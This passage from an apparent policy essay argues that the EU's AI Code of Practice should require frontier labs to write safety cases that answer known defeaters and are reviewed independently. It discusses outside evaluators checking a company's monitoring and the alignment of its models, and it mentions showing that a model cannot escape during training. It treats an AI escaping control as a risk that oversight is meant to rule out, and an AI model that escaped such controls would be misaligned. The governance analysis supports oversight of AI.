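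Independent review takes the most work of these replies. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took roughly 78 working days for one risk, so covering four risks in the same depth would take about 312. If the AI Office received 40 reports a year and reviewed them all this way, it would need about 57 full-time reviewers. The Code's chairs recommended in 2025 that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, but those people would have other work too. Reserving such reviews for the most capable models and the risks closest to a company's limits would be more realistic.

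The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, so independence alone is not enough. The reviewer needs time, access and the job of finding faults in the argument. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot that could provide some of this. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are evaluating OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, discussions with employees and publication. If they could also read the draft justification, they could check whether it fits what they have seen inside the company.

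### Does a "detailed justification" carry the same danger?

Leveson's criticism also applies to the current Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, a company justifies why the risks are acceptable, so whoever writes that part starts from the conclusion that they are. The company also has a commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

The Code has some protection against this. Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which may turn up evidence the company did not want. Companies also agree to promote a healthy risk culture, and the Code's examples include incentives that encourage unbiased assessments. These provisions make someone inside the company more likely to find bad news. But a company can still mention a worrying result in its test descriptions without addressing it in the justification.

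An explicit safety case would therefore not introduce the bias, and requiring answers to defeaters would make the bias easier to detect. The format could still make a poor argument look better. A busy reviewer may trust a neat diagram with 40 numbered claims more than two pages of prose, even if both rest on the same unsupported assumption.

For that reason, a report's format matters less than whether it answers objections. If the EU could add only one requirement, a duty to answer known defeaters (reasons the safety argument might be wrong) would probably be the best choice, because it would cost little and directly address confirmation bias. Heron's developer could write its answers in ordinary prose. A company could try to evade the duty by listing only weak objections, but the AI Office could compare the list with those raised by outside evaluators and other companies.

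OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and offers initial guidelines for training runs. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a process in which the company reviews both the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If OpenAI developed these reviews into safety cases, the one for release could serve as the justification in its Model Report, and its date would help show whether the argument came before the decision. A safety case for training would be less useful in the Model Report, because showing that a model cannot escape during training does not show that the public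 can use it safely.

### How the EU could make the change

The AI Office could issue guidance on the Code's current text, the EU could have the Code revised, or a harmonised standard could set new requirements. Guidance would be quickest, but it can only interpret what the Code already contains.

| Addition | Closest wording in the Code | Would guidance be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A claim for each risk | The company decides whether "each identified systemic risk" is acceptable (4.1) | Probably |
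| A written argument | "Detailed justification" (7.2) | Probably |
| Answers to known defeaters | Conditions under which the justification fails (7.2); limitations of safeguards (7.3) | Perhaps for the list, less clearly for the answers |
| Independent review of the argument | "External assurance as appropriate" (8.1), which concerns the company's processes | Probably not |

Signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in accordance with "any AI Office guidance on the AI Act", so the AI Office could issue guidance saying that a justification is "detailed" only if it explains how the evidence supports the conclusion. A company might object that this promise covers guidance on the Act, not the Code, but it would have trouble explaining why the AI Office's reading was wrong.

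The Commission has started to explain other parts of the Code. Its recent work on risk responsibilities, outside evaluators and embedded evaluations covers how a company is organised and who tests its models, but not how the company argues from the tests to a conclusion.

Guidance on the argument should include a worked example. The Nimrod inquiry found that the aims of safety cases were clear but there was little practical guidance on how to write one, and *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the same complaint among the main criticisms of the method. A full example for an invented model would show companies how much explanation the AI Office expects. Companies could also end up copying its wording, so it might be better to publish two examples with different kinds of argument.

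Requiring independent review of the argument would probably mean adding to the Code. When the Commission published the Code, the chairs called for regular reviews, for instance every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases. On a two-year schedule, the first review would be due in July 2027. That would be a good time to restore the "chain of reasoning" clause from the earlier drafts and to consider the proposals from GovAI and Martino Lena for making reports more comparable.

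Because the Code is voluntary, a company that disliked a stricter version could leave and stop writing Model Reports, though it would still have to comply with Article 55. This gives companies some bargaining power over costly additions like independent review.

The harmonised European standard that is meant to succeed the Code could require a safety case and describe how to write and review one. Signatories may also be able to rely on international standards where these cover the Code's provisions. OpenAI already cites ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, as an influence on its framework.

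Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn the arguments in safety cases into hard standards, because a safety case has to change with the system and its context. A standard could avoid this problem by specifying how a company must argue and who must challenge the argument, while letting the company decide what to argue.

A harmonised standard creates a further risk because developers who meet it are presumed compliant. If the standard required only a claim, an argument and a list of defeaters under the right headings, Heron's developer could write every section badly and still be presumed compliant.
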